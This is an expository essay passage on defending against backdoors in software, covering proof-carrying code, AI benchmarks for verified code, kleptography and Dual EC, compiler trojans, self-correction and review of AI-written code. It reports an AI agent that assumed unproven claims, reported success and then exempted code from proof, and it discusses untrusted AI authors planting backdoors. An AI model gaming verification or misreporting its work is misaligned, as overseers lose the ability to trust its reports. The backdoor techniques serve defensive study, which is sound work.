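A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A checker tests each step in turn, so it always finishes. Finding a proof is harder, because a search through all possible proofs stops if one exists and otherwise runs forever, and no algorithm can always tell which will happen. For the step-counting login program B, a proof of cleanliness is a proof that the machine M never halts, and no algorithm finds one for every M that never halts.

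The author can usually find a proof more easily than the reviewer, because the author knows why the code works. If the reviewer refuses code without a proof, an attacker has to supply one too.

### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that an operating system's kernel publish a safety policy and run any program that comes with a proof of obeying it. A year later, Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, worked through an example in which a stranger supplies a machine-code function that adds up the numbers in a list. The method has four parts:

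1. **Policy.** The recipient states what the code may do and what it can rely on. Here the function receives a list, may read only valid memory addresses, and must return an integer. The number 0 represents an empty list, and the address of the first item represents any other list.
2. **Verification condition.** A short program goes through the machine code and produces a logical formula. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy. Each instruction that reads memory adds the requirement that its address be valid. For each loop, the author supplies an invariant, a statement that is true whenever the loop starts another round. Here it is that one register holds a list and another holds an integer, the running total.
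3. **Proof.** The author proves the formula and sends the proof with the code.
4. **Checker.** The recipient computes the formula again from the code that arrived and checks that the proof establishes it.

The loop tests whether the list is empty before reading its first item. The formula therefore contains the claim "if r is a list and r is not 0, then r is a valid address", which follows from the policy's rules about lists. If somebody deleted the test, the recomputed formula would contain "if r is a list, then r is a valid address", which is false for the empty list, so the check would fail. Necula points out that any tampering with the code or the proof either makes the check fail or leaves the code safe. The recipient therefore doesn't need to know who wrote the code.

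The code also needs no safety checks while it runs. Necula reports that network packet filters written in machine code and supplied with proofs ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in an interpreted language.

But this policy covers only memory and types. A function that returned 0 whenever the list began with a secret number would pass too, because 0 is an integer. To rule out that backdoor, the policy has to specify what the function must return.

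### A complete and a partial specification

Suppose a routine sorts whole numbers. Its specification requires it to finish on every input and return the input's numbers, including any repeats, in ascending order. For the input 3, 1, 3, the only correct output is 1, 3, 3. Every input has exactly one correct output, so no trigger can change the output without breaking the specification.

An attacker could add a branch that returns the list in descending order if the list's SHA-256 hash equals a stored constant. Testers would practically never find the trigger. But the attacker would have to prove that the output is ascending on that branch too, and he knows a list for which it isn't. If the logic is consistent, no proof of a false statement exists, so the reviewer can reject the routine without finding the trigger or noticing the branch.

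Small omissions in the specification leave room for malicious behavior. If the specification required only ascending order, the sorting routine could always return an empty list. If it didn't require the routine to finish, the routine could hang when given a trigger input. If the routine sorted staff records by salary, the specification would allow two people with equal pay to appear in either order, and an attacker could use that order to leak one bit. The specification also covers only the returned list, so something else, such as a sandbox, has to stop the routine from opening a root shell while it sorts.

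Suppose a specification requires a login program to admit any user who enters the right password for an active account and to reject every login to a disabled account. A program with a hash-checked trigger that opens active accounts meets both requirements, because neither covers wrong passwords on active accounts. Its author can therefore supply a valid proof. To rule out the trigger, the specification needs to require that the program grant access if and only if the account is active and the password is the one on file.

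### How much verified code AI systems can write

Proofs about software used to take experts years. Verifying the seL4 microkernel, a small operating-system core, took roughly twenty person-years, and Necula thought his way of finding proofs was unlikely to scale to programs of realistic size. AI systems have since greatly reduced the effort needed to produce proofs.

Most tests of this ability use Dafny, Lean, or Verus (a tool for the language Rust). In Dafny and Verus, the author adds hints such as loop invariants, and a solver completes the proof. In Lean, the author writes out more of the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

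*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 189 Lean tasks. With one attempt at each, the best general-purpose model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of them but a successful proof for only 4.9%. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test with 161 problems. A model had to turn an English description into a formal specification, prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by a person, then write a program and prove that it met the hidden specification. No system completed more than one problem.

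Models did better when people gave them the specification and the language automated more of the proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses "vericoding" to mean writing code and its proof from a formal specification. In its tests, 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks were solved by at least one of nine models. Most solutions were under 100 lines. On an older test, in which models add missing hints to existing Dafny programs, the best score by a single model had risen from 68% to 89% in just over a year.

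Results in Lean then improved quickly. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports that Claude 4.5 Opus wrote and proved 62.1% of the programs in a version of CLEVER adapted to a more conventional programming style. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran newer agents on the original 161 problems, and the best agent completed 59. Sosso and colleagues judged the task sound for 78 of the problems, and GPT-5.4 wrote and proved a program for 72 of those. These agents had better tools and more time than the systems in the 2025 test.

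AI systems have also verified larger programs. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had agents write about 76,000 lines of security software in SPARK, a language designed for verification. The agents proved that some components, including hash functions and AES, compute the right results. For most of the rest, including all the network protocols, they proved only that the code has no run-time errors, such as reading outside an array. Philipp spent about six hours supervising the work on one encryption scheme, whereas a junior developer needed about six weeks to write a comparable version and prove it free of run-time errors.

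*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem that proves properties of existing open-source libraries. It starts from fuzz harnesses, short programs that developers write to feed a fuzzer's inputs to a library. For each of 239 harnesses in 123 libraries, an agent tried to prove that the compiled program never crashes on any input under 64 megabytes. A proof is typically about 600,000 lines long, but nobody has to read it because a proof checker verifies it.

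### Proofs of the wrong claim

An agent can get a proof accepted by weakening the claim. In Philipp's project, an agent that couldn't prove some claims inserted commands telling the prover to assume them, then reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent marked parts of the code as exempt from proof. Reviewers have to look for such assumptions and exemptions as well as check the proof. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) rejects a Lean proof if the statement has changed, even by one constant, or if the proof depends on an axiom outside the original task. Tools can check both conditions automatically.

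Mistakes in the original specification are harder to catch. CLEVER's specifications took an average of 25 minutes each to write and another 15 to peer-review. Sosso and colleagues still found errors in 80 of the 161, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. In 15 problems, the specification had "P and Q" where it needed "if P then Q". For example, "the list is non-empty and the result is its largest number" can't be true of an empty list, so no program could meet that specification on every input.

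A specification that is too weak can let a backdoor through, whereas an impossible one only blocks honest code. The three agents proved programs correct against 34, 33 and 24 of the flawed specifications, and did so more often when the error had made the specification weaker. In a sample of successful solutions, Bursuc and colleagues judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from another language. Thakur and colleagues give examples, from an earlier benchmark, of specifications that a program can meet by always returning zero.

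Philipp's agents also proved code that was wrong. The SSH protocol derives keys by hashing several values in a fixed order, and an agent swapped two of them. Every proof succeeded because no specification covered the order. The mistake appeared when the program tried to communicate with OpenSSH and the first encrypted packet failed. An attacker's change would not have to break communication, so this kind of test might miss it.

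OSS-Verify's claims are also narrow, in this case because each proof covers only the calls its harness makes. Lim and colleagues built a small library that reads data in pieces, with a harness that opens the data, reads once and closes it. The harness never crashes, so a proof succeeds. But the library limits each read to the total length of the data instead of to what remains, so a program that reads 40 bytes twice from 64 bytes of data reads 16 bytes past the end. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that try every permitted sequence of calls, though proofs about these are harder. Even then, a proof that a program never crashes would not exclude a backdoor like vsFTPd's, which opens a shell without crashing.

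### Kleptography

Some specifications deliberately let the program choose part of its output. An encryption program usually sends a nonce, a number used only once and often chosen at random, with each encrypted message. Suppose the specification requires only that the recipient can recover the message. A malicious program could encrypt the user's secret key with the attacker's public key and send the result in pieces as nonces. The recipient would still recover every message, so the proof would succeed. The attacker could collect the nonces and decrypt the key, but the nonces would look random to anyone else.

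Adam Young and Moti Yung described attacks of this kind in 1996 and called the subject kleptography. Because the program contains only the attacker's public key, a reader of the code can see that it leaks something but can't decrypt what it leaks. Bellare and colleagues note that research on kleptography usually assumes that the victim can run the program but can't read its code.

A specification can't enforce "the nonce must be random" as a condition on the output, because any single value could have come up by chance. A better approach is to make the random number r an input, so that the specification can fix the exact output for every key, message and r. The user then has to trust the source of r.

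### Dual EC

Dual EC, the random number generator that the US National Security Agency designed, could fail here. It uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. For a whole number s, sP means the point P added to itself s times. Computing sP is easy, but finding s from P and sP is infeasible.

The standard fixes two points, P and Q, and the generator keeps a secret number s. In each round, it outputs the x-coordinate of sQ without its top 16 bits, then replaces s with the x-coordinate of sP. The backdoor, as Aumasson, in *Eve's SHA3 candidate*, explains, is a number e that links the two points, so that P = eQ. Someone who knows e can do the following:

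1. Take one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, which gives a list of candidates for the point sQ.
2. Multiply each candidate by e. For the right one, e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP, and the x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number.
3. Use the next output to rule out the wrong candidates, then compute every later output.

According to Bellare and colleagues, later work showed that this allows attacks on TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. They also cite a 2013 Reuters report that the agency paid the company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products.

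A valid proof that a program implements Dual EC correctly would not remove the backdoor, which is in the standard. A reviewer has to ask where P and Q came from. If the designers had computed Q by hashing a published phrase, there would be little reason to suspect that anyone knew e.

### Errors in the checker

A single bug in a proof checker can be serious, because in ordinary logic any statement follows from a contradiction. An author who can get one false statement accepted may be able to prove that any program is clean. The bugs in BCF's proof checker for eBPF show that this risk is real.

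The usual defence is to keep the checker small. Necula's checker takes only a couple of pages of code and works for many policies. But the recipient must also trust the policy's rules about data and the program that produces the verification condition. Later versions of proof-carrying code leave the recipient less to trust by proving such rules from a description of the machine.

Lim and colleagues list the components that OSS-Verify relies on: the formal models of the processor and of Linux, the proof checker, and the compiler, operating system and hardware that the checker depends on. An error in any of these could invalidate a proof. A second checker written by other people would catch some errors in the first, but not a mistake in a processor model that both checkers use.

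### Compilers that insert backdoors

Philipp's proofs are about source code, but users run the machine code that a compiler makes from it. In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how someone could use a compiler to exploit this gap. When his compiler detects the source code of the login program, it adds a backdoor to the compiled program. When it detects its own source code, it adds both tricks to the new compiler. Thompson could then delete the tricks from the compiler's source code, and anyone who used the doctored compiler to build a new one from the clean source would still get a doctored compiler.

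One way to avoid having to trust the compiler is to prove properties of the machine code, as both Necula and OSS-Verify do. But the proof checker is also a compiled program, and a doctored compiler could make it accept a false proof.

David A. Wheeler developed another reply, called diverse double-compiling. Suppose a reviewer has a suspect compiler A, its source code, and an unrelated compiler T. In the simplest case, A was built by compiling its own source with itself. The reviewer then does the following:

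1. Compile A's source with T. The result, A1, contains different machine code from A, because T translates differently, but it should behave as A's source prescribes.
2. Compile A's source again, this time with A1, to get A2.
3. Compare A2 with A bit by bit.

If A matches its source, A and A1 translate code the same way, so A2 is identical to A. If A contains Thompson's tricks and T doesn't, A2 lacks them and the files differ. T need not be a good compiler, or even free of other backdoors, as long as it doesn't tamper with this compilation. The method requires that A always produce the same file from the same source. It shows only that A matches its source, so people still have to review that source for backdoors.

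For other software, a reproducible build gives everyone the same file, bit for bit, from the same source, tools and settings. Several people can build a program independently and compare the results. This exposes tampering with one person's build machine, but not a doctored compiler that they all use.

It also would not have exposed the xz backdoor to people who all built from the official release archive. That archive contained the planted line in the build script, so under the same conditions they would all have produced the same infected library. Comparing the archive with the public repository would have revealed the extra line, but release archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks, so a reviewer would have had to distinguish the line from harmless differences.

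## Blocking triggers without finding them

A backdoor does nothing until its trigger arrives. A defender can therefore make a backdoor useless without knowing whether it exists, either by keeping the attacker's chosen input away from the program or by never acting on one program's answer alone.

### Self-correction

In 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to get correct answers from a program that is wrong on some inputs. Their method is simplest for a linear function, one for which f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. An example is multiplying by 7 modulo 101. Suppose a program P computes this correctly, except that an attacker has made it return 0 on the input 20, where the right answer is 39. A defender who wants f(20) picks a random number r from 0 to 100, say 50, and runs P on 20 + 50 and on 50. The results are 86 and 47, so the defender gets f(20) = 86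 − 47 = 39 without running P on 20.

In general, the defender computes P(x + r) − P(r) for a random r. A fixed number plus a random one is itself random, so each call gets a random input, whatever x the attacker is counting on. *SelfTestingCorrecting*, a set of UC Riverside course notes, makes the randomness of x + r a condition of the method. If P is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, each call is wrong with probability ε, so the result is wrong with probability at most 2ε. In the example, only r = 0 and r = 20 give a wrong answer, which is about 2% of the choices. Repeating the calculation 11 times with a new r each time and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to about 1 in 37 million, but takes 22 calls instead of one.

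If a trigger is a single 128-bit input, one attempt is enough, because it fails with probability at most 2 in 2¹²⁸.

The defender needs some limit on ε, which ordinary testing provides. If P were wrong on more than 1% of inputs, it would pass 1,000 random tests less than once in 20,000 tries. So although random tests can't find a keyed trigger, they can show that self-correction will disarm it. A tester with no trusted answers for comparison can check whether P(u) + P(w) = P(u + w) for random pairs. UC Riverside calls a function approximately linear if at least 91% of pairs pass. A program that multiplied by 8 instead of 7 would pass every time, so the tester must also check that P computes the right linear function.

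The method fails if P can compute x. If P stores its previous input, it could subtract 50 from 70, detect the trigger 20, and return a wrong answer. The defender therefore has to run P as a pure function, in a sandbox that erases its memory between calls, or send the two inputs to separate copies of P that can't communicate.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* gives an example that shows how easily an original input can still reach the program despite randomization. A program adds and subtracts modulo n but is wrong on 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the defender picks a random u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. Repeating this and taking the majority answer works in the example because the errors fall on random inputs. It would not stop an attacker, because the program still receives x when it computes x + u. An attacker could make the program wrong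 whenever the first number is x, which would affect only one input in n but spoil every attempt to add x to anything.

### Functions with the right structure

Self-correction works if the answer on any input can be computed from the answers on other, random inputs. Multiplication by a fixed matrix has this property. So does the RSA signing function f, which raises a number to a secret power modulo N. Because f(xr) = f(x)f(r), the defender can pick a random r, compute f(xr), and divide it by f(r) to get f(x).

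Low-degree polynomials over a finite field also qualify. If f is a polynomial of degree 2 over the integers modulo a prime larger than 3, then f(x) = 3f(x + r) − 3f(x + 2r) + f(x + 3r). Each of the three inputs is random, so the result is wrong with probability at most 3ε. A polynomial of degree d takes d + 1 calls, and the probability of error is at most (d + 1)ε.

This protection holds for every input, so it works even if the attacker chooses the trigger. In the game that Christiano and colleagues study, the trigger is drawn at random. Obfuscating the program doesn't help the attacker, because the defender only has to run it.

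A login program has no such structure. How it handles other, random passwords doesn't determine whether it should admit someone who types "anna". Most business software is similar. For instance, one customer's discount can depend on a contract that applies to nobody else. Self-correction doesn't work for functions that may legitimately make an exception for one input.

### Nearly linear and nearly polynomial functions

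*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* extends the idea to models that predict a number from n measurements, where the true relationship is only approximately linear. The original method fails here because the measurements are real numbers in a bounded range. For example, if x is 0.9 and r is a random number between 0 and 1, then x − r lies between −0.1 and 0.9. Its distribution depends on x, and some values fall outside the range on which the model was tested.

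The defender instead picks two random points that lie on a straight line with x, gets the model's prediction at each, and extends the trend to x. Each point, taken alone, must be equally likely to fall anywhere in the permitted region. Choosing the first point at random and the second evenly along the line through x and the first point doesn't achieve this. Suppose the region is a ball in 100 dimensions and x is its centre. Half of the second points would fall within half the radius, but that inner ball makes up only 1 part in 2¹⁰⁰ of the volume. An attacker could corrupt the model's predictions throughout the inner ball without affecting its measured accuracy. The correct method picks points near the centre much less often.

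Both points tend to lie far from x, so small errors in the predictions grow when the defender extends the line. To guarantee an answer within δ of the ideal one, the model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For n = 100 measurements and δ = 1, it must be accurate to within 1/2,000. The attacker can still push the answer up or down within the tolerance δ. A refined version removes any systematic push, but it needs some examples the attacker hasn't tampered with and assumes that the noise in the true data is harmless.

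The number of calls doesn't grow with n, whereas learning a linear model from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples. This matters because a defender who can easily train a replacement doesn't need the suspect model.

For polynomials of degree d, the defender uses d + 1 points on a line, and errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)ᵈ, where n is the number of measurements. With 100 measurements and degree 3, that factor is 729 million, ignoring a constant, so a model trained on noisy data would rarely be accurate enough.

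The paper also gives a way to replace certain yes-or-no functions completely. Any yes-or-no function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether some set of the bits contains an odd number of ones. If every nonzero weight in the true function is large, a suspect program that is nearly always right must have large weights on the same parities. The defender finds these parities by querying the program, then estimates their weights again from honest examples. The attacker has practically no influence on the replacement. The method works for shallow decision trees, among other functions.

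### Scrambling the inputs of chips

Hardware designers face the same problem when they buy parts of a chip from other firms, since any part could contain a trojan. In 2011, Adam Waksman and Simha Sethumadhavan proposed scrambling the data that each part receives. A memory unit, for example, only has to return what it stored, so the chip can combine each value with a secret random number on the way in and undo the change on the way out. If a trojan in the memory is triggered by a particular value, it will then receive that value only by chance.

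A part that computes something is harder to protect, because its output on scrambled data must still be useful. Input scrambling was at first limited to specialized cryptographic operations with a structure like that of linear functions, according to *Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers* (Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues, 2018).

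### Testing amplification

In *Private Circuits III*, Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert (2016) showed how to protect any circuit. A small trusted circuit, the master, splits each input among three untrusted chips. To split a number x, it can pick random numbers a and b and hand out a, b and x − a − b. The chips then compute on the pieces, exchanging messages through the master, which assembles the answer. Everything each chip receives looks random, whatever x is.

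Data in use therefore looks exactly like random test data, so an attacker can't trigger the backdoor with a special input, known in hardware as a "cheat code". The attacker can still use a "time bomb", which goes off after a set number of uses and could wait until testing is over. The tester therefore runs each chip a secret random number of times, up to t, and then allows it only n real uses. The bomb does harm only if it goes off during those n uses, and the attacker can't predict when they begin. With up to 10 million tests and 1,000 uses, the attacker's chance of success is at most n/t, or 1 in 10,000.

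Several groups of three can then vote on each answer. Bronchain and colleagues give the limit for k groups as (4n/t)^⌈k/2⌉, where ⌈k/2⌉ is k/2 rounded up. With 13 groups, seven have to fail at once, and the limit in this example is about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁴.

Dziembowski and colleagues built one group from programmable chips, with parts costing $120, and it encrypted 2.3 million bits a second with the AES cipher. They estimated that faster connections would make it 20 times quicker. Thirteen groups could then encrypt a billion bits after seven days of testing, with a probability of error of at most 2⁻⁸⁹. At the faster speed, a week of testing would allow only about 22 seconds of use. In 2020 they corrected the statement of their first theorem, so the 2018 estimate may need adjusting. The master needs only a few hundred logic gates, about a tenth as many as the smallest published AES circuits, so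 it is much easier to inspect.

Another approach is verifiable computation, in which the chip attaches a short proof to each answer and the master checks the proof. This needs no testing and works for any number of uses, but a trojan can stop the system by supplying bad proofs.

Testing amplification carries over poorly from chips to software. The technique starts from a trusted description of a circuit and protects against whoever manufactures the chip. A company that can't make its own chips needs this protection, but someone with a trusted description of a program can usually compile and run it themselves.

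### Comparing copies and independent versions

A simpler precaution is to run several copies of the same circuit and stop if their answers differ. Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues, in *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography*, prove that 12 copies, each tested on up to T inputs, are enough to catch trojans that give wrong answers on much more than 1/T of inputs. They conjecture that two copies would be enough. The result holds only if the inputs are random and independent of each other and the function's output doesn't depend on earlier inputs.

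They also prove that no scheme of this simple kind can do much better, because all the copies can be wrong on the same rare inputs. Suppose the tester runs a million random tests on each of 12 copies, and all of them misbehave on the same one input in 100 million. The tests miss this about 89% of the time. In use, the copies agree on every wrong answer, so comparing them never raises an alarm. The same is true of copies of a program with a keyed trigger.

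The versions therefore need different authors. Suppose three teams each write a login module from the same specification, and the server admits a user only if at least two modules agree. If one module has a keyed trigger, the attacker's input gets only one vote and is rejected. Logging the inputs on which modules disagree also reveals the trigger. Each module must run in a sandbox, or the backdoored one could open a root shell before the vote. The specification must also allow only one answer to each input, or versions without backdoors could disagree and cause a false alarm. Diverse double-compiling applies the same principle to compilers.

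Unlike self-correction, comparison works for business software, but the software costs two or three times as much to write. Comparison also depends on the authors being independent. If each of three authors independently has a 10% chance of planting a backdoor, all three do so once in 1,000 cases. Bronchain and colleagues criticize a similar calculation for chips from independent factories, because there is no accepted way to estimate the chance that a given factory plants a backdoor, and several truly independent factories are hard to find.

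Honest programmers don't make independent mistakes either. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of a million random tests, far more than if their errors had been independent, and eight versions failed together on two of those tests.

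This matters less for a keyed trigger than for accidental bugs, because an honest author won't happen to include the attacker's 128-bit secret. It matters more for deniable backdoors. An attacker who knows which special case programmers tend to forget can leave it out on purpose, and another team's version may well have the same gap.

AI systems make extra versions easy to produce, but three versions from one model have, in effect, a single author. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same public code, so their versions may well share mistakes too. Knight and Leveson's result is a reason not to assume that those mistakes are independent. Versions can also share code directly. Three login servers written by different people, or by different models, would all have contained the xz backdoor if each had loaded the infected library and met the conditions for the planted code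 to run.

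## Reviewing AI-written code on suspicion

Most software exists in only one version, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. AI systems increasingly write this software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. People disagree about how far a reviewer can trust code after reading it when the AI that wrote it might have planted a backdoor.

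### The dispute

Sceptics of review argue as follows:

1. An untrusted AI can give a backdoor whatever form is hardest to detect.
2. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a backdoor.
3. Testing practically never finds a keyed trigger, even in a short program that always finishes.
4. A reviewer who finds nothing therefore has little reason to think the code is clean.

The forum post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives the simplest version of the second point. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can check whether an arbitrary program halts. Sceptics also point out that an attacker can put all their effort into one line, while the reviewer has to check every line.

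Defenders of review start from the reviewer's freedom to refuse:

1. The reviewer has to judge only the program at hand.
2. For most tasks, an honest author can write code that is easy to follow.
3. If the code is hard to follow, the reviewer can send it back without working out whether it has a backdoor.
4. A backdoor therefore gets through only if the code looks plainly correct and isn't.

The defenders are right about undecidability, because a reviewer who receives something like the Goldbach login can refuse it and ask for another program. Keyed triggers don't prove the sceptics right either, because a reader can see the code that checks for the trigger.

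The defenders' weak point is that some code looks plainly correct but isn't. Someone who finds a flaw can usually explain it in a few minutes or prove it by exploiting it, but there may still be a flaw even if nobody reports one. The dispute therefore depends on how often a planted flaw can pass for ordinary code, which neither the undecidability proofs nor the cryptographic results establish.

### Grading suspicion

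In suspicion-based review, the reviewer grades how much of the code the task does not explain. If the grade is above a threshold, the reviewer asks for a reason or a simpler version, or removes the code. Suppose the task is to add a date filter to a sales report. On a scale from 0 to 10, a clumsy loop might score 1 and a new network connection 8. With a threshold of 3, the reviewer accepts the loop and asks why the connection is needed.

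Veracode (2007), a software security company, listed four kinds of application backdoor: special credentials, hidden functions, unintended network activity, and tampering with settings that security depends on. These suggest what kinds of code should get a high suspicion score.

A reviewer can give this grade without finding a flaw. In *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (2020), Wheeler marked programs as suspicious if they used constructs an experienced programmer would question, such as a compiler option that redefines a standard function. He reasoned that such code invites further review even if the reviewer can't see what is wrong with it.

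Wheeler also quotes an account of MISRA C, a set of rules for writing critical software in C. A programmer may break one of its guidelines only if doing so is necessary and safe, and "a peer can easily and quickly be convinced of both". This makes the programmer responsible for explaining the exception.

Suspicion-based review is weaker than refusing all code that a sound checker can't prove clean. It accepts code by default, so it can't guarantee that the code it accepts has no backdoor. But it works on ordinary code that comes without a proof.

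### Rejecting code without an exploit

In a comment on an AI safety forum, Biswas argues that an attacker can sometimes build a working exploit when an equally capable reviewer cannot. The example is a function that should report whether a number is odd. It hashes the number and returns "true" if the hash equals a stored constant. Otherwise, it checks the number in the normal way. Only the attacker knows the number behind the stored hash, so a rule that required an exploit before rejecting code would accept this function. Biswas proposes sorting programs into "definitely safe", "definitely backdoored" and "suspicious".

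The reviewer has enough reason to reject the function without finding an exploit. Checking whether a number is odd takes one operation and doesn't require hashing. Nobody has explained where the constant came from, and the extra branch can only leave a correct answer unchanged or make it wrong by reporting an even number as odd.

As Biswas wrote it, the function is almost certainly clean. Its inputs are ordinary integers, which usually have 32 bits, and the chance that any of them has a SHA-256 hash equal to the example's constant, 354, is about 1 in 10⁶⁷. Rejecting the function would therefore be a false alarm, but it would do no harm, because the function does the same job without the branch.

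### Honest code that looks suspicious

False alarms do more harm when the program needs the suspicious code. A paid program may check customers' licence keys against stored hashes, or check the seller's signature on each key. As with stored passwords, the specification distinguishes this check from a backdoor, because the company asked for it and can say what a valid key should unlock. If a valid key also gives administrator rights, the reviewer should reject the code.

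The reviewer can also replace the constant. If an AI wrote a signature check and supplied the public key, it might have kept the private key. The company can generate its own key pair and put the new public key in the program, which makes the AI's private key useless. The same precaution works for code that checks signatures on software updates.

A feature flag is a setting that turns on new code for only some users. The reviewer may see no need for that code yet, and ordinary use never reaches it. But the flag has a name and an operator can turn it on, so testers can run the code behind it. A reviewer can also require every flag to have an owner and a removal date. A branch that runs only when a request contains a value with a certain hash has no such switch, so the reviewer should treat it as a keyed trigger.

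Some code without a backdoor is full of strange constants. SHA-256 uses 64 of them, which come from the cube roots of the first 64 prime numbers, so a reviewer can recompute them. An explanation should lower the grade if the reviewer can check it in this way, but not if it merely sounds good, because an AI can write a plausible comment for any constant. Wheeler quotes the organiser of a contest for misleading JavaScript, who admitted that he found it easier to skip over code with a good comment above it. Several contestants had used this trick by adding links to a well-known programming help site.

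### Flaws that pass as mistakes

A reviewer can reject unreadable code, so the hard cases are readable flaws that can be exploited without a secret and look like mistakes. On 5 November 2003, Larry McVoy noticed a change in a secondary copy of the Linux source code that had no record of approval. Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) reports that someone had apparently broken into the server holding that copy and added two lines to wait4, a function that programs use to wait for something to happen.

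The lines seemed to return an error if a program running as root called wait4 with a certain pair of options. In C, "== 0" tests whether a value is zero, while "= 0" sets it to zero. The new code used "= 0" on the caller's user number, and user number zero is root, so any program that called wait4 with those options gained unrestricted rights over the machine.

The kernel developers became suspicious before they understood the flaw. One wrote only "That looks odd". Another then asked whether it was an attempted backdoor and pointed out that the next line made the error code useless. McVoy (2003), in *Re: BK2CVS problem*, agreed that it was a backdoor and admitted missing the single equals sign.

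In the same email thread, Szepe (2003) pointed to an extra pair of parentheses that stopped the compiler from warning about the equals sign. The parentheses are weaker evidence of intent than they seem because, as a reader of Freedom to Tinker's article noted, the line wouldn't compile without them, and many programmers add them out of habit. Another reader argued more convincingly that even with the correct "==", the check would have made no sense, because it would have forbidden a harmless pair of options, and only for root. A reviewer could have rejected the lines on that ground without noticing the missing equals sign.

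Wheeler studied 40 entries to a 2004 contest for programs that appear to count votes correctly but don't. Five simple measures, such as compiler warnings and a ban on easily confused letters and digits, exposed 30 of them. Another should have triggered a warning but didn't because of a compiler bug, and Wheeler judged another six suspicious. The other three would probably have got through. One of these tested twice for a lower-case "n" when it should have tested for "n" and "N", which anybody might do by accident. Wheeler chose the measures after learning what the tricks were, so they might work less well against new tricks.

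Paragon Initiative Enterprises, a software company, won a 2015 contest with a backdoored login program that contained no stored secret. The backdoor was disguised as a fix for a real problem. Many sites reject an unknown user name faster than a wrong password, which reveals who has an account. To even out the delay, the program checks the password entered for an unknown user against a randomly generated dummy password. It should then always refuse the login, but it returns the result of the check instead. The random number generator is predictable and the login page reveals some of its output, so an attacker can work out the dummy password, enter it with a made-up user name, and log in as user number 1, who is usually the administrator.

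The winner's account says that a developer in a hurry could have made every one of these choices, and that one function came almost unchanged from a real project. It also says that the company's own experts would have spotted the problem immediately. A less specialised reviewer could ask why a login for a user who doesn't exist can ever succeed. (The published code seems to contain an accidental bug too. In PHP, a database query that finds no user still counts as successful, so the program would reach the dummy password only if the query itself failed.)

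### Whether intent matters

A reviewer who finds "=" where "==" belongs can correct it without deciding whether it was deliberate. Wheeler found that many contest entries exploited common mistakes, so tools that catch such mistakes also catch some planted flaws.

Whether a flaw was deliberate affects what the reviewer does next. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of planted flaws and only asks for each to be corrected. An attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one flaw through, and loses almost nothing each time one is caught. If the reviewer concludes that the first flaw was deliberate, they can stop accepting the author's code and reread what they accepted earlier.

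In the Linux case, the best evidence of intent was how the change arrived. It apparently came through a break-in, and Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Back-Door Hack Attempt Discovered* (2003) reported that it carried the name of David Miller, a long-standing kernel developer who hadn't written it. An AI coding assistant would submit a planted flaw by the same route as the rest of its code, so a reviewer wouldn't have this kind of evidence. The reviewer can instead count unexplained security flaws and examine all of a model's code more closely once it has produced several. This is sensible even if all the flaws were accidents, since a model that makes a mistake once may well have made it elsewhere.

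### What changes when the author is an AI

Asking a colleague to rewrite 200 lines may take a day of their time and strain goodwill. An AI can do it in minutes, so a reviewer can send back code that merely looks odd. The reviewer still has to read the new version, which may contain a new flaw. Asking for a shorter version reduces the amount to read.

A human programmer caught planting a backdoor may lose their job or go to prison. An AI has no career to protect, and nobody knows whether the prospect of being withdrawn would deter it. The company that sells the AI has a reputation to protect, but may not know about the backdoor. A long record of good changes is also weaker evidence of trustworthiness for an AI than for a person, because the company can replace the model with a new version under the same name.

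In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) argues that writing code by hand tests the programmer's understanding, since people who don't understand a program rarely manage to change it correctly. Approving an AI's change after it passes automated tests doesn't check the reviewer's understanding, and people tend to overestimate their own understanding. He adds that language models produce code that looks plausible even when it is wrong. If so, a reviewer who relies on code looking odd will miss more errors. Spinellis bases these claims on general psychology and on how the models work, not on measurements of code review.

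### How much AI-written code people review

Reviewing code on suspicion requires somebody to read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. By the end of that period, AI had written about 90% of new pull requests. Their number had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

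| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

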